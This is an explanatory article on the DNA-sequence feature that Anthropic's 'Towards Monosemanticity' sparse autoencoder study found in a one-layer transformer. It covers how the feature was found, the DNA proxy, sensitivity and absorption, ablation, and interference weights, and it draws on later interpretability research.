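# The DNA feature in Anthropic's "Towards Monosemanticity" study

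## How the DNA feature was found

A/1/2937 is a feature, or pattern of internal activity, in a small language model. It appears when the model reads long uppercase strings of the letters A, T, C and G, which biologists use to write DNA sequences. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic presented it in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) as one of four detailed examples of a method for splitting a neural network's activity into parts that a person can understand. Their study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that examines the internal workings of trained networks.

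A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that can be a whole word, part of a word or a single symbol. At each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It reads a DNA sequence as a series of tokens such as AGT and GCC. A layer of neurons does part of the computation that turns these tokens into a prediction. Each neuron outputs one number per token, which is zero when the neuron is off and larger the more strongly it fires.

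Searching for a DNA detector among single neurons usually fails, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. One neuron in the study's model, for example, fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one kind of input monosemantic. An observer who sees a polysemantic neuron fire can infer very little about what the model has detected.

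### Superposition

A popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the idea geometrically. The outputs of 512 neurons at one token form a vector in a 512-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space. Only 512 directions can be exactly at right angles to one another, but many more can be almost at right angles. When one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too, which is called interference. If each feature is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, overlapping features seldom occur together and interference stays low. DNA is a good candidate for superposition because most text contains none.

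Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in tiny networks trained to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored more than two, at overlapping angles, when the features were sparse. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up on a much larger model, concludes from these experiments only that superposition occurs in at least some situations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list it among the core hypotheses in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

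Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because they can arise without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that feature directions can be at right angles to each other but rotated away from the neuron axes, so that every neuron mixes several features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training favors a polysemantic neuron. Their example has a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the best achievable loss (the average penalty for a poor prediction) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires in two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. So A/1/2937 could be a real direction in the model even if superposition is not why the neurons are polysemantic.

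### The model and its training text

Bricken and colleagues chose about the simplest language model in which this problem comes up. It is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with one attention block and one MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the MLP block processes each token's information separately. A vector of 128 numbers, the residual stream, carries each token's representation through the model. The MLP expands this vector to 512 neurons, applies a ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) and projects the result back down to 128 numbers.

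The model's small size let the researchers train it for very long, on 100 billion tokens, and they expected it to contain fewer features in total than a larger model. Because no layers follow the MLP, each feature also has a nearly linear effect on the model's output scores, which makes its influence on predictions easy to compute. "Towards Monosemanticity" acknowledges that this near-linearity may make its results less likely to carry over to deeper models.

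The training text was the Pile, a public collection of 22 datasets that includes a great deal of biomedical writing. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) lists full-text articles from the archive PubMed Central as 14.40% of the collection by weight and PubMed abstracts as another 3.07%. Patent backgrounds, at 3.65%, may also contain some DNA sequences. Haeussler, Gerner and Bergman (2011), in *Annotating genes and genomes with DNA sequences extracted from biomedical articles*, searched 153,513 open-access articles from PubMed Central and found DNA-like strings in 22.6% of them. Fewer than a tenth of those articles had the strings only in supplementary files, so roughly one article in five printed DNA in its main text. The most common length was 20 letters, which suggests PCR primers, the short synthetic strands that laboratories use to copy a chosen piece of a genome. The sample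 dates from 2010, a decade before the Pile, so it gives only a rough idea of how common such strings are.

### The sparse autoencoder

To find features, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It has one hidden layer, in this case with 4,096 units, eight for every neuron in the MLP. For each token it takes the vector x of 512 neuron activations and computes

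f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

Subtracting b_d removes a learned offset common to all tokens. Multiplying the result by the encoder matrix W_e gives 4,096 weighted sums, one for each feature. Adding b_e shifts each sum, so a negative entry in b_e acts as a threshold, and the ReLU then sets any negative values to zero. The resulting list f holds the features' activations at that token. Most features fire rarely, typically on between one token in a thousand and one in a million.

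The decoder rebuilds the original vector from this list:

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, written as 512 numbers. The decoder multiplies every active feature's direction by its activation, adds the results and puts the offset back. The DNA feature is defined by one row of W_e, which detects it, and one column of W_d, which gives its direction.

Training adjusts all these weights to minimize

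L = average over tokens of ( ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁ )

The first term is the squared error between the true activations and the rebuilt ones, and it keeps the features faithful to the model. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of all feature activations multiplied by a constant λ. Because of this penalty, a feature stays on only where it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. Without it, a hidden layer this wide could copy its input perfectly in countless ways, few of which would mean anything to a reader. "Towards Monosemanticity" also fixes every column of W_d at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the columns to match.

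Recovering 4,096 feature values from 512 numbers means solving 512 equations in 4,096 unknowns, which have infinitely many solutions. Sparsity narrows them down. For example, two features can share a single dimension if one points up and the other down, so that the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. When only one is active, the sign of h shows which, and its size shows how strongly, so ReLU(h) returns f₁ and ReLU(−h) returns f₂. When both are active, they partly cancel and the reading is wrong, but this happens less often when the features are rarer. Shi and colleagues report that, in idealized models, a single linear map that reads back every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of how many are active at once. A method that searches for a sparse solution can work with a number that grows about in proportion.

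Doing that search exactly is NP-hard, which in practice makes it too slow for large cases. The autoencoder approximates it with far less computation. *Towards Monosemanticity* suggests that using a weaker algorithm may be an advantage, because a more powerful one might find features that the model's own layers could not read. A parallel study, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), used the same basic method and allowed for activations from other parts of a model, including the attention heads and the residual stream.

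To get training data, Bricken and colleagues ran the model on 40 million passages from the Pile and sampled the activations at 250 tokens in each, which produced 10 billion vectors. Training used just over 8 billion of them, without repeats, in 1 million steps of 8,192 vectors. Four times early in training, they looked for hidden units that had not fired for 12,500 steps and reset them to match inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

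The autoencoder received only activation vectors, without labels or text, and nothing in this process was specific to DNA. The researchers worked out afterwards what its features responded to. For each context they wanted to examine closely, they chose the most active feature.

In the DNA feature's name, A/1/2937, A is the main transformer, 1 is the dictionary learning run, and 2937 is the feature's number within that run. A dictionary is the full set of features from one run. Neurons have labels of the form A/neurons/67. "Towards Monosemanticity" uses the first two parts of the name because it also covers a second transformer, B, trained from a different random starting point, and dictionaries of several sizes trained on both transformers.

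### The quality of run A/1

Of the 4,096 features in A/1, 168 are dead: they fired on none of 100 million dataset examples. Another 292 fired on fewer than one example in a million and had other odd properties. "Towards Monosemanticity" suggests that these rarely active features may be a by-product of autoencoder training with no counterpart in the model. Its later analyses exclude both groups, leaving 3,636 features. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication was published alongside the study, found no dead features in an autoencoder for a different one-layer model, but a much larger share of its features, more than half, fired on fewer than one token in 10,000.

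"Towards Monosemanticity" also reports that A/1 recovers 79% of the loss reduction that the MLP layer provides. To get this number, the researchers first set all 512 neuron activations to zero and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. They then replaced the true activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which made predictions worse by only 21% as much.

"Towards Monosemanticity" calls the 79% figure an overestimate of how much of the model is explained, because a model with its MLP zeroed out may be an especially bad baseline. It also mentions that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP can reach similarly high percentages. According to the study, the missing part probably contains a long tail of rare features, so each further gain would take more features than the last. The figure is almost no evidence of how good A/1/2937 is, because it averages over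 all kinds of text. A feature for something as rare as DNA could be excellent or useless without noticeably changing the average.

### The tests and the choice of cases

The other three worked examples are features for Arabic script, for Hebrew, and for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. For each of the four, Bricken and colleagues try to establish the same five claims:

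1. Specificity: when the feature is on, the context is usually present.
2. Sensitivity: when the context is present, the feature is usually on.
3. Downstream effect: the feature changes the model's predictions in a way that suits the context.
4. Not a neuron: the feature does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. Universality: dictionary learning on a different model finds a similar feature.

"Towards Monosemanticity" tests its first three claims about the feature with a proxy, a computed score for whether a piece of text belongs to the feature's context. The study focuses most on specificity, since a feature that fires only in one rare context cannot be polysemantic in the usual way.

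The third claim matters because an autoencoder sees only activations, which partly mirror the training text, so it could in principle pick up a pattern in the data that the model never uses. "Towards Monosemanticity" tested for this by shuffling the entries of each weight matrix in the trained model and running dictionary learning on the shuffled model. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, and the rest were hard to interpret. Yet when Anthropic's model Claude wrote explanations of features and used them to predict activations, the shuffled model's features got a higher median score than the trained model's, because single-token features are easy to describe. A clear description of when a feature fires is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything. The feature's effect on the model's predictions is better evidence, because the autoencoder isn't trained on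 that effect.

Bricken and colleagues say that the four features are "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". Each context has a distinctive set of characters, so a short program can recognize it. Text about fantasy games, their counterexample, has no such set. This selection does not affect the measurements on A/1/2937, and one good case is enough to show that dictionary learning can produce a feature of this kind. But four hand-picked features are not enough to tell what share of the dictionary is equally clean, or whether features for more abstract subjects would pass the same tests if proxies could be written for them.

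"Towards Monosemanticity" used human scoring to assess the dictionary as a whole. One author rated 412 ranges of activation from 162 features and neurons on a scale that runs to 14, without knowing which were features and which were neurons. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features. This evidence extends beyond the four chosen features, but it depends on one person's judgment, whereas the DNA feature has a mechanical check.

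## When the feature fires

Checking whether A/1/2937 tracks DNA requires deciding, for every token in a sample of text, whether that token belongs to a DNA sequence. The sample is far too large to read by hand, so Bricken and colleagues compared the feature's activations with their proxy instead.

### The DNA proxy

For a string of text s, the proxy is

log( P(s|DNA) / P(s) )

P(s|DNA) is the probability of the string if it is random DNA. Each of A, T, C and G has probability 1/4, so a string of n letters has probability 4⁻ⁿ. P(s) is the probability of the string in the dataset as a whole, which the researchers estimate by multiplying the frequencies of the string's tokens. A score above zero means the string is more probable as DNA than as ordinary text. The researchers chose a logarithm because a feature adds to the logits roughly in proportion to its activation, and logits are on a logarithmic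 scale. Training should therefore favor features whose activations follow a log-likelihood.

Here is an example with invented frequencies. Suppose that AGT and GCC each account for one token in a million. Together they spell six DNA letters, so the score of AGTGCC is

ln( 4⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹² ) ≈ 19.3

In other words, the string is about 240 million times more probable as DNA than as ordinary text.

A feature's activation at one token can depend on the tokens before it. The proxy therefore scores several strings that all end at that token and keeps the highest score, so that English text before a DNA sequence doesn't lower the score. In "primer AGTGCC", the string that begins at AGT scores 19.3, and the longer string that includes "primer" scores far lower because most of its letters never occur in DNA.

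Every string must also contain at least two tokens. CAT could be three bases or the animal in capital letters, and without this rule it would almost certainly count as DNA, because a three-letter token scores above zero whenever it makes up less than 1/64 of all tokens.

The proxy's scores fell into two well-separated groups, so Bricken and colleagues used only the sign, treating the proxy as a yes/no test. The groups are distinct because nearly any string of two or more tokens made up entirely of the letters A, T, C and G scores well above zero, while a single other character can push the score below zero.

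The appendix gives no probability for foreign characters in the DNA model, but in the base64 model it sets this probability at 10⁻¹⁰. With the same value and the same invented frequencies, the space in TGG AGT changes the score to

ln( 4⁻⁶ × 10⁻¹⁰ / 10⁻¹² ) ≈ −3.7

If the whole sequence is in spaced triplets, a longer string scores even lower, because each additional triplet adds a space and lowers the score by another 13.4. A biologist would recognize the sequence as DNA at once, but the proxy does not classify it as DNA.

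### Agreement between the feature and the proxy

The yes/no proxy has a Pearson correlation of 0.8 with the activations of A/1/2937. That is high, but one correlation mixes specificity with sensitivity. For two rare yes/no signals, it is approximately

√( specificity × sensitivity )

A value of 0.8 could mean that both are 0.8. It could also mean perfect specificity with a sensitivity of 0.64, or the reverse.

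The feature's activation also varies in strength, which lowers the correlation even for a perfect detector. If a feature fired exactly when the proxy was positive, with activations spread evenly between zero and some maximum, its correlation with the proxy would be only about 0.87. A correlation of 0.8 therefore doesn't imply any particular error rate, such as one in five.

Examples of the feature firing give more direct evidence of specificity. Bricken and colleagues drew ten random examples with activation above 6.0, and all ten were DNA sequences. If only three quarters of such firings were on DNA, all ten would still be DNA about one time in eighteen. The result makes it unlikely that the feature responds strongly to several unrelated things, but the sample is too small to distinguish a specificity of 90% from one of 99%.

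The feature matches the proxy less well at low activations, where it often fires on tokens the proxy rejects. Many of these firings could be correct, because the proxy rejects spaced triplets and so misses a lot of real DNA. Others could be mistakes. Elsewhere in the study, the researchers say there may be undetected polysemanticity at low activations. One cause they suggest is that the learned direction is at a slight angle to the ideal one, which would make the feature respond weakly to things it should ignore. Weak firings change the model's predictions less than strong ones do.

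### Cases where they disagree

To see which explanation was right, Bricken and colleagues examined random examples at four levels of activation, including zero. The examples included text that the proxy classified as DNA and text that it did not. They judged that the feature was indicating a DNA sequence in all but two of the disagreements. These sequences fell outside the proxy's alphabet because of spaces, as in TGG AGT, punctuation, or missing bases.

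The two exceptions are apparently the cases that the study describes next. In one, the feature fires on the apostrophe and hyphen in 5'-TCT, where 5' marks the end of the strand that biologists write first. These characters are not DNA, but DNA is likely to follow them, and an ablation showed that the feature helps to predict it. In the other, the proxy correctly classifies the text as DNA, but the feature doesn't fire until the next token.

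The feature may miss the first few tokens of a DNA sequence, though by the end of a long one it is the only feature active. The delay matters more in short sequences. At three letters per token, a 20-letter primer makes about seven tokens, so a feature that missed the first two would be inactive for more than a quarter of it. Missing two tokens would make little difference in a sequence of several hundred letters.

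The grid supports the researchers' view that the feature is a better DNA detector than the proxy is. It has three weaknesses as evidence:

- **Size.** The discussion mentions only one case in which the proxy answers yes and the feature is off, and this is the kind of case that shows poor sensitivity.
- **Sampling.** The researchers picked examples separately for each level of activation and each answer from the proxy. The mix in the grid therefore doesn't match the mix in the dataset, and nobody can read an error rate from it.
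- **Judgment.** The researchers decided for themselves whether each disputed string was DNA, knowing what they hoped to find. A string such as TGG AGT leaves little room for bias, but shorter or messier ones might.

The comparison also counts the feature and the proxy as agreeing when both miss a DNA sequence. This could easily happen with lowercase sequences, because the proxy would reject them and Bricken and colleagues describe the feature as responding to uppercase strings. If the feature does not fire on lowercase DNA, the 0.8 does not reflect it. In that case, "sensitive to DNA" may be too broad a description, and "sensitive to DNA in capital letters" would be safer.

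### The other three features

Bricken and colleagues calculated the same kind of correlation for their other three worked examples, and DNA has the highest:

| Context | Correlation with proxy | Reasons for disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | The proxy rejects spaces, punctuation and missing bases; the feature can start late |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features cover some tokens, including the prefix "al-" |
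| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another feature covers the first part of many split characters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts other kinds of string |

These numbers are a poor basis for ranking the features, because the base64 figure is low mostly due to a flawed proxy. That proxy gives each of 64 characters an equal chance and compares the result with average text, so it accepts many rare strings of letters and digits that are not base64. Hexadecimal strings, which use only the digits and the letters A to F, pass easily, although the model's dictionary has a separate feature for them. Even DNA can pass. With the invented frequencies used above, AGTGCC gets a base64 score of ln(64⁻⁶ / 10⁻¹²), or about 2.7. A base64 feature that correctly ignored DNA and hexadecimal would therefore correlate less with the proxy. The DNA proxy is instead too narrow, which lowers the DNA feature's correlation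 when it correctly fires on TGG AGT.

For Arabic script, the shortfall comes partly from the feature itself. In the random examples, it failed to fire on five instances of "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a second Arabic feature fired on them instead. The tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main feature typically fires only on the second. By contrast, the study describes A/1/2937 as the only feature in the dictionary devoted to DNA.

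Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic feature fires, an enrichment of more than 600 times. The share rises with activation, from 25% when the feature is barely on to 98% when its activation is above 5. The text of "Towards Monosemanticity" gives no equivalent percentages for DNA. The Arabic numbers make it plausible that many of the weakest DNA firings are false, but they aren't conclusive because the two proxies fail in different ways, and the grid suggests that the DNA proxy is wrong about a good number of these firings.

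### Sensitivity in later studies

In 2023 most interpretability researchers judged a feature by looking at texts on which it fired. This shows how specific the feature is but very little about its sensitivity, because it leaves out every text on which the feature should have fired but did not. For example, the parallel study *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* describes a feature that fires only on apostrophes but misses some of them.

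Later researchers measured sensitivity directly and often found it poor. In an informal research note, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), three members of the Monosemanticity team looked at features from a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Because the concepts involved had no simple proxy, they had a newer Claude model rate how relevant a concept was to each of 160,000 snippets of text, then checked whether the matching feature fired anywhere in the most relevant ones. Features for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not. One snippet about the growth of nerve fibers got the top relevance score of 10, but the brain science feature did not fire anywhere in it. Other features often fired where the main one did not, which led Anthropic to suggest that a family of features may represent a broad topic together.

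DNA is a much narrower subject than brain science, so this result may be weak evidence about A/1/2937. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) is a better comparison because it tested features of all kinds. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short texts on which it fired and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write similar ones. They then measured the share of the new texts that made the feature fire. This test doesn't use a written description of the feature, so a bad description can't make a sensitive feature look insensitive.

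The main test used a dictionary of about a million features from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable from their examples, 82 (about 6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or less.

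The new texts might have been poor matches for the features' real examples, so Tian and colleagues had human raters judge them blind. The raters called 79% of the texts that had failed to trigger a feature indistinguishable from that feature's real examples. They said the same of 83% of the real examples mixed in as a control. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated. The features had therefore failed to fire on texts that looked to people just like the ones that triggered them.

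Most features with clear examples are also sensitive, so A/1/2937, the DNA feature, probably is too. But its ten clean examples above 6.0 don't rule out low sensitivity, because the 82 low-sensitivity features could have produced similar ones. Tian and colleagues also left out of their sample any features that fired fewer than 15 times in 2 million tokens or that often stopped firing when their examples were cut short. These filters removed 79% of the features in the largest dictionaries. A DNA feature could be rare enough to fall below the 15-firing cutoff.

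Tian and colleagues also found that larger dictionaries have less sensitive features on average. In Gemma Scope, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Sensitivity declined with size in all seven types of autoencoder they tested. This trend suggests that A/1, with only 4,096 features, should have relatively sensitive ones, but the models being compared are very different.

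Dictionary size may not be what lowers sensitivity in every type of autoencoder. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied TopK autoencoders, which keep only the k highest-scoring features at each token. Using the language model GPT-2, they varied dictionary size and k separately and measured sensitivity, or how often a feature stayed on when the text was reworded. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, while quadrupling the dictionary size changed it by less than 0.02. Many rare features scored just above the cutoff, where a small change in wording let another feature take their place.

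A/1/2937 can't fail in this way because its autoencoder uses a ReLU. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a ReLU feature switches on or off regardless of how the other features score. The findings of Huang and colleagues are therefore a reason to be careful with the width trend, but they don't cast doubt on the DNA feature in particular.

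### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is one known cause of missing activations in autoencoders like A/1. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named it in *A is for Absorption*. It arises when one feature implies another, as the word "short" implies a word that starts with S. The autoencoder can include the general feature in the specific one and leave the general one off when the specific one fires.

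The sparsity penalty favors leaving a general feature inactive when a more specific one applies. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length one and are both present at strength 1. Two separate features would reconstruct the activations perfectly with a total activation of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them would do equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the L1 penalty, so training favors the single feature whenever the specific case occurs. The general feature still fires in all its other cases, and its examples look consistent.

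Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause in a small artificial model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only together with another, more general one, the autoencoder's feature for the general one stopped firing when both were present.

The researchers then found absorption in Gemma 2. One feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S but stayed off for "short", where a feature for that word fired instead. The "short" feature's direction contained a small component of "starts with S". Ablating the feature damaged the model's ability to name the first letter, but the ablation had no significant effect if the researchers removed that component first, so the "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general feature. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested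 on language models, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

The study's observations count against absorption in the DNA feature, A/1/2937. Absorption would require a narrower DNA feature that fires in its place, perhaps on GAATTC, a site that a common laboratory enzyme cuts. But A/1 has no other feature devoted to DNA, and late in a long sequence no other feature is active that could have absorbed anything. The Arabic feature's gap at "al-" does look like absorption, because a narrower feature fires exactly where the main one fails, although nobody has run the ablations that would confirm it.

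The first few tokens of a sequence are harder to judge because Bricken and colleagues do not say which features are active there. A feature for a particular token could be active instead of the DNA feature. A simpler possibility is that the model's activations on the first token look much like those for an acronym, since only ordinary prose comes before it. A ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of neuron activations, and Zhang and colleagues prove that it can pick out a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates every instance of the concept from everything else. If the activations for first tokens and acronyms are that similar, no threshold could make the feature fire on the first token of every sequence without also firing on acronyms, and a feature that starts firing at the second or third token will make fewer mistakes.

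## What the feature does to the model's predictions

A feature can closely track DNA without affecting the model's predictions. The autoencoder's training did not use the model's output, so Bricken and colleagues treat any effect on the predictions that fits the DNA interpretation as separate evidence that the model uses the feature.

Later studies made this evidence more important by showing that features with tidy firing patterns are easy to get. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with randomized weights. They had a language model describe each feature and then use the description to identify the tokens on which the feature fired. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as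 those from the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, so the result may apply less to a one-layer transformer.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar problem with autoencoders that keep some parts random instead of training them freely. One of these averaged 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version.

### From activation to logits

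A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. No layers follow the MLP in this model, so Bricken and colleagues can estimate a feature's effect on every logit by multiplying its direction by a few matrices:

logit weights of feature i = d_i · W_down · π · L · W_unembed

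- d_i is the feature's direction, with one number for each of the 512 neurons.
- W_down is the MLP's output matrix. It turns the 512 numbers into 128, which the MLP adds to the residual stream.
- π subtracts the average of the 128 numbers from each of them.
- L multiplies each number by a fixed scaling factor.
- W_unembed turns the 128 numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary.

Together, π and L approximate layer normalization, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. The real step divides by the standard deviation of the 128 numbers, which changes from token to token, whereas L is constant. The approximation can therefore give the wrong size for a feature's effect at a particular point in the text. It is less likely to put the tokens in the wrong order, because the real divisor is the same for all 128 numbers and so scales all of the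 feature's logit weights by the same factor.

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logit weights matter. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero.

The tokens whose probability A/1/2937 raises most are all combinations of nucleotides, such as AGT and GCC. They form a separate group, with larger increases than most of the vocabulary. Few tokens consist only of the letters A, T, C and G, so this is unlikely to have happened by chance.

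As an invented example, suppose the feature has an activation of 6 and a logit weight of 0.5 for the token AGT. It then adds 6 × 0.5 = 3 to AGT's logit, which multiplies the token's odds by e³, or about 20. A probability of 1% would become about 17%.

The feature raises the logits of many DNA tokens at once, and these tokens share the probability it adds. If their combined probability were 10% and each logit rose by 3, their combined probability would rise to about 69%, divided in the same proportions as before. A feature like this makes DNA in general more likely but has little effect on the relative probabilities of AGT and GCC.

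The average feature shows a less clear match between when it fires and which tokens it promotes. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude a description of when each feature fires and asked it to judge whether the feature promotes particular tokens. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Ablation and the 5'-TCT case

Logit weights could still exaggerate what a feature does. The weights might be too small to matter even when multiplied by the activation, other features might make the same tokens so improbable that raising their logits has no effect, or the approximation of layer normalization might be poor. Bricken and colleagues checked for these problems with ablation, which measures how the predictions change when the feature is removed.

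They run a passage through the model as far as the MLP and use the autoencoder to compute the feature's activation f at each token. At every token in the passage, they then replace the MLP activations x with

x − f · d

where d is the feature's direction. Finally, they let the model finish its computation and record how the log-probability of each actual next token changes. In the invented example, removing the feature would cut AGT's probability from 17% to 1%, and if AGT did come next, the loss there would rise by about 2.8.

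This procedure subtracts one feature and leaves the rest of x unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In a one-layer model, the MLP's output at one token affects only the prediction of the next token, so any change in that prediction comes from the feature's activation at the preceding token.

The study's most informative DNA example is the string 5'-TCT, where feature A/1/2937 activates on the apostrophe and hyphen. Neither character is a DNA letter, but the activation doesn't appear to be a mistake, because removing the feature made the model worse at predicting the strings that followed.

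A better description of A/1/2937 may therefore be "DNA comes next". Bricken and colleagues argue that every feature they found in the one-layer model can be described in two ways, by what it responds to and by what it promotes. Another of their features fires most strongly on "the" in mathematical text and promotes nouns such as "denominator". It also fires on adjectives such as "special", which fits what it promotes because noun phrases follow those too.

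The two descriptions differ again at the end of a sequence, where the current token is DNA but the next one is not. In an Arabic example, removing the Arabic feature worsened the prediction of every token in Arabic script but improved the prediction of a period. The DNA feature probably also worsens the prediction of the token that follows a DNA sequence, although the study doesn't describe such a case.

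The 5'-TCT result is a single case, and it shows the direction of the effect but not its size. Anthropic's online interface shows ablation effects for every feature on sample passages, but the study's text reports no average for the DNA feature. The end of a long DNA sequence would be a good place to measure one, because A/1/2937 is the only active feature there and no other feature could compensate for its removal.

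### Forcing the feature on

Ablation tests what the model loses without a feature. Bricken and colleagues also did the opposite, holding a feature at a high value where it would normally be off. They gave the model the prefix 1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10, which has an obvious continuation, set the Arabic feature to its highest observed activation and sampled new text. They report that text generated this way matches the feature's interpretation.

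The study's text describes this experiment in detail only for Arabic. For DNA, it reports the logit weights and the ablation, but no sample generated with A/1/2937 held at its maximum. Doing so would presumably turn the list of numbers into a string of nucleotides.

If the experiment made the model write DNA sequences, the model might continue writing them after the researchers stopped holding the feature active. Bricken and colleagues describe a feedback loop of this kind for base64, in a smaller dictionary of 512 features. The base64 feature raises the probability of tokens such as Qg and zA. When the model generates one of them, the token activates the feature again, which makes another base64 token likely.

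Extending this loop to DNA is an inference from the fact that A/1/2937 fires on nucleotide tokens and its top output tokens are also nucleotides. The loop would end when the model sampled something else. If each new token had a 95% chance of being DNA, for example, a run would last about 20 tokens on average. The loop doesn't occur when the model is only reading, because the next token then comes from the text. The loop is a side effect of learning from documents in which one base64 or DNA token usually follows another. Bricken and colleagues point out that the model did not learn such features so that they would work together.

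*Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a feature in Qwen3-8B whose activation rises sharply when the model gets stuck in a repetitive loop. Amplifying the feature made normal responses more repetitive, and suppressing it reduced repetition in responses prone to it. The feature responds to repetition in general, so this loop is not a direct counterpart of the base64 one. Amplifying and suppressing A/1/2937 in the same way would show whether a DNA loop exists.

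### Top tokens in deeper models

In a deeper model, a feature's top tokens can be a poor guide to its effect, because later layers transform its output before it reaches the logits. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, amplified each one on a neutral prompt, and measured whether its top tokens became more probable. Features in the first half of the network had almost no such effect, while those in the last third often had one. The top tokens of one early feature were spellings of "primary", but amplifying it strongly made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary".

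Anthropic reported a related problem in an informal note in May 2026. Its researchers collected ten groups of features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when suppressed, and the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick it out. On a scale where 0 is perfect, the right feature's average rank was 0.457 when Claude saw only examples of the features firing. Adding the top tokens improved it only to 0.446, while adding the later features that each feature influences improved it to 0.381.

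A/1/2937 doesn't have this problem, since no later layers can change its meaning. But the studies do limit what its list of tokens implies about larger models, where a DNA feature in an early layer could fire on the same sequences and have a very different effect.

### Interference weights

Even in a one-layer model, a list of the tokens a feature raises most can be misleading. The DNA feature affects the logits through the residual stream, which has only 128 dimensions for the whole vocabulary. Any direction that raises AGT will therefore overlap with the directions of some unrelated tokens and raise them too.

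Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity (a measure of overlap from −1 to 1) of about ±1/√128, or ±0.09. Among 10,000 random directions, the closest to a given one would have a similarity of about 0.34. A trained model's directions are not random, but the calculation shows how an unrelated token could get a sizable weight by accident. Researchers call such a weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

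One of the features in "Towards Monosemanticity" fires on abbreviations for the journal PLOS ONE, as in @pone.0082392, and predicts the period. A feature in the second transformer fires on almost exactly the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.98, yet the logit weights of the two features are negatively correlated. Only the period has a high weight in both. Bricken and colleagues attribute the other weights to interference, and suggest that the feature's effect on tokens that are already implausible may not matter.

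Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, tested this explanation in a network small enough to show which weights were useful. The network had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then recover them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The product WᵀW gives the effective connection from every feature to every other one. These connections are called virtual weights because the network doesn't store them separately. With enough dimensions, each feature would connect only to itself, but in 20 dimensions the features also connect to one another.

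The researchers classified each virtual weight by how much the loss changed when they removed it. The histogram resembled the logit-weight histograms from 2023, with many interference weights around zero and a small group of useful weights to the right. They then trained a second network from a different random start and plotted its weights against the first network's. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, and the interference weights were unrelated between the two, much as in the 2023 scatter plots.

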